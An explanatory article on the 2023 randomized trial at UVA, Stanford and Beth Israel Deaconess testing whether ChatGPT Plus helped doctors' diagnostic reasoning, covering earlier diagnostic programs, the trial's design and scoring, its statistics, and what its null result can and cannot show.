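# The randomized trial of ChatGPT Plus as a diagnostic aid for doctors at UVA, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess

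## Computer-aided diagnosis before the trial

Between 29 November and 29 December 2023, researchers from the University of Virginia (UVA), Stanford University and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave 50 doctors a set of difficult written cases. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid chat service, which then gave access to GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no statistically significant difference between the scores of the doctors with the chatbot and those with their usual references, but the chatbot alone scored higher than both groups. *JAMA Network Open* published the paper on 28 October 2024, and the University of Virginia School of Medicine issued a news release, *Does Chat GPT Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* (2024), on 13 November.

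Goh and colleagues called the chatbot's lead over the doctors unexpected. Researchers had by then been testing diagnostic programs for decades, and many assumed that a doctor and a program together would do better than either alone.

### How doctors reach a diagnosis

A doctor starts with findings from the history (what the patient reports), the physical examination, and laboratory tests and scans. The doctor uses these to draw up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain them. For a sixty-year-old with sudden chest pain, the list might include a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta and acid reflux. The doctor then weighs the findings for and against each condition, orders whichever test would best tell them apart, and re-ranks the list as results come in. The final diagnosis is the condition at the top when the doctor has to commit. It can still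 be wrong, sometimes because the right disease was never on the list and sometimes because the doctor stopped looking after finding a plausible answer.

The 2023 trial recruited both residents and attendings, the two grades of doctor who diagnose patients in American teaching hospitals. Residents have finished medical school and are training in a specialty under supervision, which takes three years in internal medicine. Attendings have completed that training and have final responsibility for the patient.

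A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot here means an LLM used through a chat window. The user types a request in ordinary language, called a prompt, and the model generates an answer piece by piece. Developers don't have to write medical rules into the model, because its ability to work on a patient's case comes largely from the medical writing in its training text. The model can produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and the quality of its answers depends partly on how the user words the prompt.

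Developers usually measure such systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which tests the program on its own. In a clinic, the doctor decides what to type, how much of the answer to read and whether to believe it, so an accurate program may not help much if the doctor asks the wrong question. Goh and colleagues gave roughly this reason for running a trial, saying that hospitals were already introducing LLMs as aids to doctors who stayed in charge, and that benchmarks did not test that arrangement.

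In a randomized trial, researchers assign the tool at random, so the two groups should be roughly alike in skill and experience. If their results differ by more than chance would produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the tool. If the doctors had chosen for themselves, those who used the chatbot might have been stronger or weaker diagnosticians to begin with, and nobody could have separated the chatbot's effect from that difference in skill.

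### Written cases as a test, 1959 to 1994

The idea that a machine might help with diagnosis is nearly as old as the digital computer. In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, published in *Science*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to describe how physicians reason. Logic first eliminates the diseases that are inconsistent with the findings. Probability then ranks the ones that remain, and value theory guides the choice of treatment when the diagnosis is still uncertain and the possible mistakes have different consequences.

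The probability step rests on Bayes' rule. For a disease D and a set of findings F,

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F)

The chance that a patient with these findings has the disease depends on how often the disease produces the findings and on how common the disease was to begin with. Suppose that of 1,000 patients with some complaint, 10 have disease A and 100 have disease B, and that a certain rash appears in 90% of those with A but only 20% of those with B. Nine patients then have A and the rash, and twenty have B and the rash. A doctor who sees the rash and picks A because the rash is so typical of it has chosen the less likely disease. A computer always includes how common each disease is in its calculation, provided that somebody has supplied the numbers.

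Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, also credit Ledley and Lusted with the practice of judging medical programs on complex written cases. The favourite source of cases became the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At each conference, an expert receives the record of a real and usually baffling patient at Massachusetts General Hospital, reasons towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues, and then learns the answer. According to Brodeur and colleagues, developers of every kind of diagnostic program, from early Bayesian systems to symptom checkers, have tested their programs on this series. One such program, Internist-1, built by Jack Myers and his group at the University of Pittsburgh, did about as well on 19 of the published cases as the hospital's own clinicians, but less well than the invited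 experts.

*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an essay in the same journal, conceded that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants, so doctors who had heard for decades that computers would soon help with hard diagnoses had good reason to be sceptical.

By the early 1990s several programs were on sale, but they had undergone little independent testing. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) reported a test of four programs for internal medicine: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (Quick Medical Reference, a descendant of Internist-1). Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 diagnostically challenging cases, all from real patients. The researchers entered each case into the four programs using the vocabulary that each developer provided, because none of the programs could take a case as a doctor would write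 it. Each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the experts drew up a list of their own.

The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* recounts that this share fell to roughly 35% to 45% when Berner and colleagues counted only the top five or ten suggestions. The experts considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions relevant, and the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. No program was best on every measure.

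However, each of these unwieldy programs suggested, on average, about two further diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant when they saw them. This happened even though the experts were ten specialists working on cases they had written up themselves.

In *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, the editorial that accompanied the study, Kassirer (1994) gave the programs a grade of C. Later findings were similar. In the meta-analysis *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, the four programs retrieved the correct diagnosis in 62% to 81% of cases, but results varied so widely between studies that the averages are not very reliable.

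The 105 cases outlasted the programs but have never been released to the public, because a test loses its value once the people or programs taking it may have seen the questions, and their keepers wanted to reuse them. In 1994 the obvious danger was that a developer would tune a program to known cases. An LLM raises the same problem on a much larger scale, since its training text may include any case report that has ever been online, along with the answer. The team behind the 2023 trial therefore took its six cases from Berner's set, and Goh and colleagues reason that these cannot have been in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI has not disclosed that data, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

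### The doctor and the computer together

Despite the programs' mediocre results, Berner and colleagues recommended them for physicians able to pick out the relevant information and ignore the rest. This is the old expectation in its most practical form. The program stores more than a doctor can remember but has no judgment, so it should suggest diagnoses and the doctor should decide among them.

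Testing whether a diagnostic program helps doctors requires doctors to use it. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, complained that most earlier studies had measured only the computer's accuracy. They recruited 216 people at three academic medical centres, with equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students, and trained them to use one of two diagnostic programs, Iliad or QMR. Each participant worked through nine cases from a pool of 36, listing possible diagnoses before and after consulting the program.

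Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using a program and in 45.4% afterwards. They added a correct diagnosis in 232 consultations (12.0%) and dropped one in 117 (6.0%). Students gained more than residents and faculty did, and QMR helped more than Iliad. No group reconsidered the same cases without a program, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the case a second time.

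In the same year, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, examined whether doctors could do the sorting required of them in the 1994 paper. In the study, 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, used QMR on written cases that the researchers had graded by difficulty and by how good the program's output was likely to be. The physicians did better where the output was better, and they could use a helpful suggestion even when it appeared among irrelevant ones. This supports the idea that doctors can filter the program's output, but this study also had no control group, and the cases on which the doctors did well included the easier ones.

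Ten years later, in 2009, Charles Friedman, who had led the three-centre study, published the classic statement of this expectation. He proposed that a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. He called this the "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, the field that studies how information and computing serve medicine, and drew it as an inequality between a brain plus a computer and the brain alone. He meant it to shift the field's attention from replacing people to helping them think.

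Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, objected to the name "theorem", arguing that Friedman had not deduced his statement from anything and that it was an intuitive hypothesis, too general to prove or falsify. They also called it "subject to refutation in practice", which is hard to reconcile with calling it unfalsifiable. It seems fairest to read the theorem as a design goal that a particular tool can fail to meet. Maojo and Kulikowski pointed to computer systems that had made work worse because the organisations introducing them understood neither the work nor the people doing it.

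Friedman's inequality is also weaker than the popular version of it. He compared the assisted person with the unassisted person, and left out the computer on its own. In 1994 the omission hardly mattered, since nobody would have let Iliad diagnose patients unsupervised. It matters a great deal once the program is better than the doctor, as a little arithmetic makes clear. Say that a program is right in a share *p* of cases, and that a doctor who consults it rejects a share *r* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The two together are right in

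p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

of cases, which is more than *p* only if (1 − p)c is larger than pr. With a program that is right half the time, the doctor need only correct errors more readily than she rejects right answers. With a program that is right nine times in ten, she has to be nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. A doctor can thus gain from the program, exactly as Friedman predicted, and the pair can still do worse than the program would have done without her.

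*Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) defends the stronger claim. It proposes a new version of the theorem, in which a health system that "continuously optimizes human-AI collaboration will outperform humans or AI alone". Jonathan Chen, the second author, was also the last-named author of the 2023 trial. The article is a viewpoint and reports no new data. Its claim is also hard to disprove, because if some combination of doctors and AI does worse than the AI alone, one can always reply that the collaboration had not been optimized enough.

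### GPT-4 and the hard cases of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within three months, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, three doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess, had tested it on 70 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, the traditional test. In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (2023), they reported that its first choice agreed with the final diagnosis in 27 cases (39%) and that its differential included the final diagnosis in 45 (64%). Mathias (2023) repeated these figures in a news brief the day after publication. Kanjee and Rodman later worked on the 2023 trial.

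The 64% hit rate falls within the range that Berner's four programs had covered three decades earlier, but the cases were different, so the numbers do not allow a ranking. The hit rate also does not reflect an important change, which is that GPT-4 took the case in plain English. GPT-4 did not depend on unusually long lists either. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* reports a similar exercise on 75 of the Massachusetts General cases, in which GPT-4 produced about 15 different diagnoses per case over four attempts, against about 17 from the human discussants, and included the correct one 68% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, needed 30 diagnoses to reach 48%.

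The figure also depends on how strictly the answers are graded. Brodeur and colleagues, who count very close diagnoses as well as exact ones, report 72.9% for GPT-4 on the same 70 cases that Kanjee and colleagues used. Those cases were published in 2021 and 2022, before GPT-4's release, so some of them may have been in its training text. The larger limitation for anyone deciding how to use the model in a hospital was that Kanjee and colleagues tested GPT-4 without a doctor using it.

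Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google posted *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* as a preprint on 30 November 2023, one day after the 2023 trial began, and *Nature* published it in 2025. They used 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a Google LLM that they had optimized for diagnostic reasoning. Twenty clinicians took part, and two of them read each case. Each first wrote a differential diagnosis unaided. One of the two, chosen at random, then revised it using search engines and standard medical references, while the other used those resources plus the LLM.

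The main measure was top-10 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared among the first ten on the list. Clinicians scored 33.6% without any aid, 44.4% with search and references, and 51.7% with search, references and the LLM. The last two figures are the ones relevant to Friedman's theorem, since looking things up also helps. The LLM added about seven percentage points to the accuracy achieved with search and references (p = 0.03, meaning that a gap this large would be unusual if the LLM made no difference).

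By the end of November 2023, there was decent evidence that an LLM could make doctors better at listing the right disease, at least with a purpose-built model and published cases. In the same preprint, however, the Google model alone listed the right disease in 59.1% of cases, about seven percentage points more than the clinicians using it.

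## How the trial was run in late 2023

Unlike the Google team, Goh and colleagues used a chatbot that any doctor could subscribe to, and they graded each doctor's written reasoning as well as the diagnosis. A score of 80% in the 2023 trial therefore does not mean that a doctor got 80% of the diagnoses right.

### The doctors and their hour

The team recruited through email lists at Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and UVA. Residents and attendings with training in internal medicine, family medicine or emergency medicine could take part, and the team offered residents $100 and attendings up to $200. Fifty doctors licensed in the United States took part, 26 attendings and 24 residents. Forty-four worked in internal medicine, five in emergency medicine and one in family medicine. Their median time in practice was three years. The trial's preprint, *Influence of a Large Language Model on Diagnostic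 Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, March 2024), describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to come. The results therefore apply most directly to fairly junior internists with ties to large teaching hospitals.

ChatGPT had been public for a year, and most of the doctors had tried an LLM, but few used one often. Eight had never used one, six had used one once, 15 used one less than once a month, 13 used one at least monthly but not weekly, and eight used one every week.

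The researchers stratified the randomization, assigning attendings and residents separately so that each group had 13 attendings and 12 residents. With only 50 doctors, a single draw could easily have put 16 attendings in one group and 10 in the other. The researchers did not stratify by experience with LLMs, and by chance nine of the 25 doctors in the chatbot group used an LLM more than once a month, compared with 12 of the 25 in the control group. If practice helps doctors get more out of a chatbot, this put the chatbot group at a slight disadvantage, but a difference of three people is too small to support a firm conclusion.

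Study coordinators supervised the doctors in small groups, with 39 doctors joining by video and 11 working in a computer laboratory. Each doctor had one hour to complete up to six vignettes, which appeared in random order on an online form. The doctors were told to put the quality of their answers ahead of the number completed.

Both groups could consult whatever they normally used at work. The preprint lists UpToDate, Epocrates (another medical reference service) and Google as examples. The researchers explicitly told the control group not to use any LLM. The chatbot group had the same references plus a study account for ChatGPT Plus, and the researchers saved the transcripts. The trial therefore compares references plus a chatbot with references alone. Doctors in the chatbot group could still look everything up in UpToDate if they preferred.

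Doctors in the chatbot group received no training in writing prompts and no instructions on when or how often to use the chatbot. They could paste in the whole case at the start, ask a single narrow question, or use the chatbot only to check a finished answer. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived used it (technical faults destroyed the other three transcripts).

Goh and colleagues deliberately let the doctors decide for themselves how to use the chatbot, because they wanted to test chatbots as hospitals were then supplying them, with little or no training. This made the trial a study of effectiveness, which tests whether a tool helps as people actually use it, rather than efficacy, which tests whether it helps when people use it as intended. The choice is reasonable, but if the chatbot group does no better than the control group, readers cannot tell from the trial alone whether the chatbot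 was unable to help or the doctors did not know how to use it well.

Following the intention-to-treat principle, the researchers analysed all doctors in the groups they were randomly assigned to, however little they used the chatbot. Leaving out the doctors who ignored it would have undone the randomization, since those doctors might be unusually confident or hurried.

### Six cases out of 105

Four physicians on the research team chose the vignettes from Berner's 1994 set of 105 cases. They first agreed to look for a broad range of diseases and to exclude exceedingly rare conditions and simple cases with only a few plausible diagnoses. Each physician then read at least 50 of the cases alone and picked at least ten that met these criteria. Finally, they met again and agreed on a ranked list. This procedure, the nominal group technique, makes people commit to a view before they hear anyone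 else's, so that one forceful person cannot decide the outcome at the start.

The team tested the cases and the grading on 13 people outside the trial, who completed 65 cases in total. None finished more than six cases in an hour, so the trial used six. All the doctors saw cases from this same set, which is a small sample of medicine. In the preprint, Goh and colleagues note that national licensing assessments have used 12 cases over eight hours.

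The cases were at least 30 years old, so the researchers updated the laboratory reports, for example by using the modern abbreviation AST for a liver enzyme that the originals called SGOT. They also removed phrases that would give the answer away. Where a case mentioned "livedo reticularis", the edited version described a purple, red, lacy rash. This made the test harder and more like seeing a patient, because doctors had to recognise the rash from its description before they could look up the diseases linked to it.

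The vignettes were still much easier than a real patient in another way, because a clinician had already gathered and summarized the history, examination findings and test results. A doctor in the trial never had to notice that a patient was hiding his drinking, or decide which of forty pages of records to read. Goh and colleagues say that this format isolates diagnostic reasoning but leaves out interviewing and gathering data, so they warn against reading the trial as support for a chatbot that diagnoses without a doctor. Neither the doctor nor the chatbot had information that the summary left out, but in ordinary work only the doctor could have gone back to the patient for it.

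### The structured reflection grid

Goh and colleagues thought that checking only whether the right disease was on the list was too shallow, since a doctor can guess the right answer, or reason carefully and still choose the wrong one of two close candidates. So they used structured reflection, an exercise from research on how doctors think, in which a doctor lists the evidence for and against each diagnosis before choosing one. Doctors do something similar when they write the "assessment and plan" at the end of a clinical note.

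In the trial, the exercise took the form of a grid. For each case, the doctor typed in:

- the three most likely diagnoses
- for each of them, the findings that supported it and the findings that opposed it
- the single most likely diagnosis
- up to three next steps, such as further tests

The answers were free text, so a doctor had no options to choose from.

Graders gave up to one point for each plausible diagnosis. They gave zero to two points for each set of supporting findings and each set of opposing findings, with one point for a partly correct answer. The final diagnosis earned two points if it was the best available answer, and one if it was only plausible or was right but too vague. The next steps earned zero, one or two points. The trial's primary outcome was the diagnostic reasoning score, which was the percentage of available points earned on a case.

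The main text of the paper does not give a total score, and it does not make clear whether the two points for next steps apply to each of the three steps or to all of them together. Brodeur and colleagues, who later gave the six vignettes to a newer OpenAI model, describe the same scheme as giving zero to two points for each of up to three steps, which would make the total 23. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same vignettes and scoring, calls it a 19-point scheme and scores the final diagnosis and the next steps together from zero to four. If the final diagnosis is worth two points, the next steps must be worth two in all. The remaining 15 points then match three plausible diagnoses at one point each and six sets of findings at two points each.

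The group scores in the preprint support a maximum of 19 points. They are given to one decimal place, and several match whole or half points out of 19: 63.2% is 12 points, 73.7% is 14, 76.3% is 14.5 and 78.9% is 15. None of these percentages matches a whole or half point score out of 23. The split into 3, 12, 2 and 2 is still an inference, but it fits everything except the one sentence in Brodeur and colleagues.

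### A sample answer, scored

An invented case, easier than those in the trial, shows how the points add up. A 62-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure has sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is 168/90 in the right arm and 126/78 in the left. The pulses in his legs are normal, his legs are not swollen, and his oxygen level is normal. So are his electrocardiogram and his troponin, a blood marker of damage to the heart muscle. A chest X-ray shows widening around the aorta. The best answer is aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. One doctor's answer might look like this, with the points that a grader could reasonably give:

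| Part of the grid | The doctor's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis 1 | Heart attack | 1 of 1 |
| Findings for | Sudden chest pain, history of high blood pressure | 2 of 2 |
| Findings against | Normal electrocardiogram, normal troponin | 2 of 2 |
| Diagnosis 2 | Aortic dissection | 1 of 1 |
| Findings for | Pain spreading to the back | 1 of 2 |
| Findings against | (left blank) | 0 of 2 |
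| Diagnosis 3 | Clot in the lung | 1 of 1 |
| Findings for | Chest pain | 1 of 2 |
| Findings against | Normal oxygen level, no leg swelling | 2 of 2 |
| Final diagnosis | Aortic dissection | 2 of 2 |
| Next steps | Urgent CT scan of the aorta | 2 of 2 |
| **Total** | | **15 of 19 (79%)** |

The doctor named the right disease and the right test but lost all four points for evidence. She mentioned neither the X-ray nor the difference between the arms, described the pain of a lung clot too vaguely, and gave no evidence against a dissection, though the normal leg pulses would have counted.

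Suppose she had filled in the same grid but chosen heart attack as her final diagnosis. A grader who found that plausible would take off one point, leaving 14 of 19, or 74%. A grader who called it wrong would take off two, leaving 68%. Either way, she would lose no more points than she did for the box she left blank. In a hospital, the same mistake could mean that the patient receives blood-thinning drugs, which make the tear more dangerous, instead of surgery.

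Naming the right disease as the final diagnosis earned 2 of the 19 points, while the evidence for and against the listed diagnoses earned up to 12, or 63%. Graders gave no point for listing a wrong diagnosis, but they did not penalise sound reasoning about it, so a doctor could apparently collect most of the evidence points for three diseases that the patient did not have.

This scoring is defensible as a measure of reasoning, which Goh and colleagues set out to measure, but it also rewards thorough writing. A busy doctor with ten minutes for a case may lose a point for a finding she knew but thought too obvious to type, while an LLM fills every box at length in a few seconds. This could account for some of any gap between the chatbot and the doctors, but readers can't tell how much from the total score.

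The trial's two secondary outcomes were the accuracy of the final diagnosis and the time doctors spent on each case. The researchers graded each final diagnosis as incorrect, partly correct or most correct. They then repeated the analysis with the top two grades merged, because the difference between them might not matter to a patient.

### The chatbot without a doctor

To test GPT-4 by itself, the researchers wrote a prompt, following published advice on prompting and refining the wording over several attempts. They used the same wording for all six cases, adding each case's vignette and the questions the doctors had to answer. A physician on the team entered the prompts and did not alter the responses. Because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, the team ran each case three times in separate sessions, producing 18 answers.

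The preprint calls this prompt "few-shot", meaning that it included at least one worked example, and adds that the human participants received the same example. The published paper calls it "zero-shot", meaning that it included none. The later description is presumably a correction. The difference matters somewhat because a worked example would have shown the model how full an answer should be, and fullness is important when most of the points are given for evidence.

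"Model alone" is a slightly misleading name. No treating doctor was involved, but people had selected the facts in the vignette, and people who knew the grid well had carefully prepared the prompt. The comparison is therefore between what GPT-4 could do with that prompt and what doctors in the chatbot group got from it with prompts they had to write themselves under a time limit.

The researchers mixed the model's 18 answers with the doctors' and had them graded without telling the graders which were which. The trial was single-blind, since the doctors knew whether they had a chatbot. The graders could still see the style of each answer, and by late 2023 many readers could recognise ChatGPT's even, complete sentences. The paper does not report whether the graders could tell. In a later experiment with emergency-room patients, Brodeur and colleagues took more care. They converted the diagnoses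 of models and doctors into lists of the same format, then asked the graders to guess the source. The graders mostly answered that they could not tell.

### How far the graders agreed

Three board-certified physicians on the research team, Jason Hom, Andrew Olson and Adam Rodman, graded the answers. They had practised on the pilot answers and revised the grading scheme where they or the pilot participants found it unclear. Two of them graded each case independently. If their scores differed by more than 10% (two or more points on a 19-point scale), they met and tried to agree. The scheme allowed for several correct answers, and the graders decided by consensus which answers counted as correct. In the follow-up by Everett and colleagues, graders had sample answers to guide them, but only the final diagnosis had a correct answer fixed in advance.

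A scheme that leaves so much to judgment is useful only if different judges give similar scores. Goh and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the graders' agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what guessing would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. If they agree on 83% of answers and would have agreed on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.33 / 0.50, or 0.66. The trial used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses, so scores of 14 and 15 count as closer than scores of 8 and 15. The weighted kappa was 0.66, which the researchers call substantial agreement and within the usual range for studies of diagnosis.

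Later studies using the same scheme reported both higher and lower agreement between graders. Everett and colleagues report 0.91, but this is an intraclass correlation, which is not directly comparable with a kappa. Brodeur and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.42, but they graded just six answers, all from one model and nearly all with very high scores, and kappa tends to be low when scores hardly differ. The scheme seems reliable enough to compare groups of doctors, but too rough to distinguish two individuals whose scores are a point apart.

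The researchers also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which indicates whether the parts of a test rise and fall together. For a test with k parts,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the parts / variance of the total)

Variance measures how widely scores spread. Suppose a test has two parts, each with a variance of 4. If scores on the two parts are uncorrelated, the total has a variance of 8, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 8/8) = 0. If everyone gets the same score on both parts, the total has a variance of 16, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 8/16) = 1.

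Alpha for the grid was 0.64, below the common threshold of 0.7, though Goh and colleagues say that other measures of clinical reasoning do no better. When they removed the final diagnosis from the calculation, alpha rose to 0.67. The change is small, but shortening a test normally lowers alpha, so the rise suggests that doctors' scores for the final diagnosis were only loosely related to their scores on the other parts. A single combined score can therefore hide a difference in how well doctors set out the evidence or in how often they name the right disease.

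In the preprint, Goh and colleagues used these figures to argue that adding more cases would probably not have changed the result. The figures don't support that conclusion, because alpha describes how the parts of an answer go together, not whether six other diseases would have suited the chatbot better or worse. The published paper omits the argument and says that no set of vignettes can cover all of medicine.

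### Fifty doctors, several cases each

The researchers could expect 200 to 250 scores, four or five from each of 50 doctors. These scores were not independent, because a doctor who diagnoses one case well is likely to do well on the others. A doctor's fifth score therefore adds less information than the first score from a new doctor. Treating all the scores as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

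A linear mixed-effects model deals with this by dividing each score into parts:

score = overall average + chatbot effect + doctor + case + remainder

The researchers wanted to estimate the chatbot effect, which applies only to the doctors who had the chatbot. The "doctor" term is how far a particular doctor tends to score above or below the others, and the "case" term is how far scores on a particular vignette tend to be above or below scores on the others. The "case" term is needed because many doctors did not finish all six vignettes and each doctor saw them in a different order, so one doctor might have faced more of the hard ones. The remainder is whatever these terms do not explain.

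How much the repeated cases reduce the information depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is here the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between doctors. If each doctor completes m cases, then n scores are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. From the pilot data, Goh and colleagues expected ρ to be between 0.05 and 0.15. At 0.15, 250 scores from 50 doctors are worth 250 / 1.6, or about 156.

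To decide how many doctors to recruit, the team calculated that 50 would give the trial more than 80% power, meaning more than an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (p < 0.05) if the true difference in scores was eight percentage points. The calculation assumed that scores had a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. On a typical case, marked out of 19, a difference of eight percentage points is about one and a half points.

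Under the team's least favourable assumptions, 200 scores and ρ = 0.15, the scores carry as much information as about 138 independent ones, or 69 in each group. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the difference between the two groups, is then 16.2 × √(2/69), or about 2.8 points. A result has to be roughly two standard errors from zero, or about 5.6 points, to be significant. If the true difference is eight points, slightly more than 80% of trials of this size will produce a significant result.

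For a true difference of four points, the same calculation gives a power of only 30% to 40%, depending on which of the team's assumptions one uses, so a trial of this size would miss a modest benefit more often than it detected one. Trials with only 50 participants generally have to be planned around a large effect, and the researchers had planned for one.

Three runs of GPT-4 on the same case resemble each other more than the answers of three different doctors do, so the researchers treated all 18 of GPT-4's own answers as the work of a single participant who had attempted each case three times. The analysis therefore compares one participant with a group of doctors, and its margin of error is much wider than it would be with 18 independent answers. The researchers classed this comparison as secondary and exploratory. The other secondary outcomes were also exploratory, and the researchers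 did not adjust them for the number of comparisons, which raises the chance that one of them would look significant by luck.

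## What the trial found and how much it can show

The 50 doctors completed 244 cases, 125 in the chatbot group and 119 in the control group. The median diagnostic reasoning score per case was 76% in the chatbot group and 74% in the control group. After allowing for differences between doctors and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated that access to the chatbot raised scores by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8 (P = .60).

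The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8. The P value means that if the chatbot made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 60% of such trials, far above the 5% threshold for significance.

The main analysis left out cases that doctors had started but not finished. The team had planned in advance to repeat the analysis with those cases included, and doing so barely changed the estimate. The difference became 2.0 percentage points, with an interval from −4.1 to 8.2.

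### Half a point out of 19

In the preprint, Goh and colleagues give the medians to one decimal place, as 76.3% for the chatbot group and 73.7% for the control group. On the 19-point grid, these are 14.5 and 14 points, a difference of half a point. The middle half of scores ran from 12.5 to 16.5 points in the chatbot group and from 12 to 16 in the control group, so both ends of that range also differed by half a point.

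Half a point is very little on this grading scheme. The doctor in the aortic dissection example lost a full point for describing the pain of a lung clot too vaguely, and two graders could differ by a full point on the same answer without having to discuss it.

The adjusted difference was smaller still, at 1.6 percentage points before rounding, with an interval from −4.4 to 7.6. In grid points, that is a gain of 0.3, with an interval from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.4. This estimate differs from the gap between the medians because the mixed-effects model compares averages and accounts for which cases each doctor happened to reach.

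UVA Health's version of the university's news release, *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?*, gives 76.3% and 73.7% as "median diagnostic accuracy". The final diagnosis is worth only two of the 19 points, so a doctor who filled in everything else perfectly but chose the wrong disease would still score 89%. Most readers would take the percentages to mean that the doctors named the right disease in about three cases out of four, which the score can't show.

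### What the interval rules out

"No significant difference" means that the trial could not rule out an effect of zero. The much stronger claim of "no effect" would need a narrow interval around zero, and the interval in the 2023 trial is 12 percentage points wide. Its centre is the estimated gain of 1.6 percentage points. A gain of 3.2 points is as far from that estimate as no gain is, so the data support both equally well.

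To show that two approaches are equivalent, researchers decide beforehand on the largest difference they would consider trivial, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. Goh and colleagues set no such margin because they designed the trial to detect a benefit. If they had chosen 3 percentage points, a little over half a point on the grid, the interval would have extended beyond the margin in both directions.

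In his review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) writes that the confidence interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, and that the trial is not evidence of equivalence. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, adds that some disadvantage is also possible. Sánchez is less careful in his summary table, where he classes the claim that access to an LLM did not improve doctors' scores as "demonstrated". By his definition, one suitable randomized trial is enough for that label. This works for a trial that found a benefit, but a null result can only rule out effects outside its confidence interval.

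The 2023 trial rules out a large loss in performance. Doctors who had the chatbot probably did at most about 4 percentage points worse on average than those who didn't, which is some reassurance that a fluent but fallible program would not badly mislead them on cases like these. The trial also rules out a gain of 10 or 15 percentage points.

The team designed the trial to detect a gain of 8 percentage points, which is right at the upper edge of the confidence interval. The upper limit is 8 in the published, rounded interval, 7.6 before rounding, and 8.2 when unfinished cases are included. A gain that large is unlikely on these data, but the trial did not firmly rule it out.

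The trial was also slightly less precise than planned. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 under the team's least favourable planning assumptions. With a standard error of 3.1, a trial has roughly a 74% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 percentage points, instead of the planned 80% or more.

In a small British study, Healy and colleagues set out to replicate the 2023 trial with 22 doctors, each of whom answered questions on four vignettes, two with an LLM and two without. Comparing each doctor's scores with and without the LLM removes most of the noise from differences in skill. The doctors scored 73.7% with the LLM and 66.3% without it (P = .001). The cases and software differed from those in the 2023 trial, so the two studies may not have measured the same effect. But the gain of 7.4 percentage points is just inside the confidence interval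 that Goh and colleagues reported, so the results do not contradict each other, even though only the British study found a significant benefit.

Goh and colleagues wrote in their March 2024 preprint that access to GPT-4 alone "may not improve" diagnostic reasoning in practice. In the final paper, published that October, they made the stronger claim that access alone to LLMs "will not improve" it. The numbers were the same in both versions, and they fit the more cautious wording better.

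### Time per case

Doctors with the chatbot took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 seconds for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was larger, at 82 seconds in favour of the chatbot group, probably because the control group had more very slow cases. The slowest quarter of cases took at least 788 seconds in the control group and at least 668 seconds in the chatbot group.

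The confidence interval for the difference in time per case runs from 195 seconds faster with the chatbot to 31 seconds slower, so the trial doesn't establish whether the chatbot saved doctors time.

Goh and colleagues report a P value of .20 for this difference in the abstract and the text, but .15 in the table. The confidence interval implies a value of about .16, so the table is close to right. The .20 appears to be .15 rounded to .2, with a zero then added. The difference is not statistically significant with either value.

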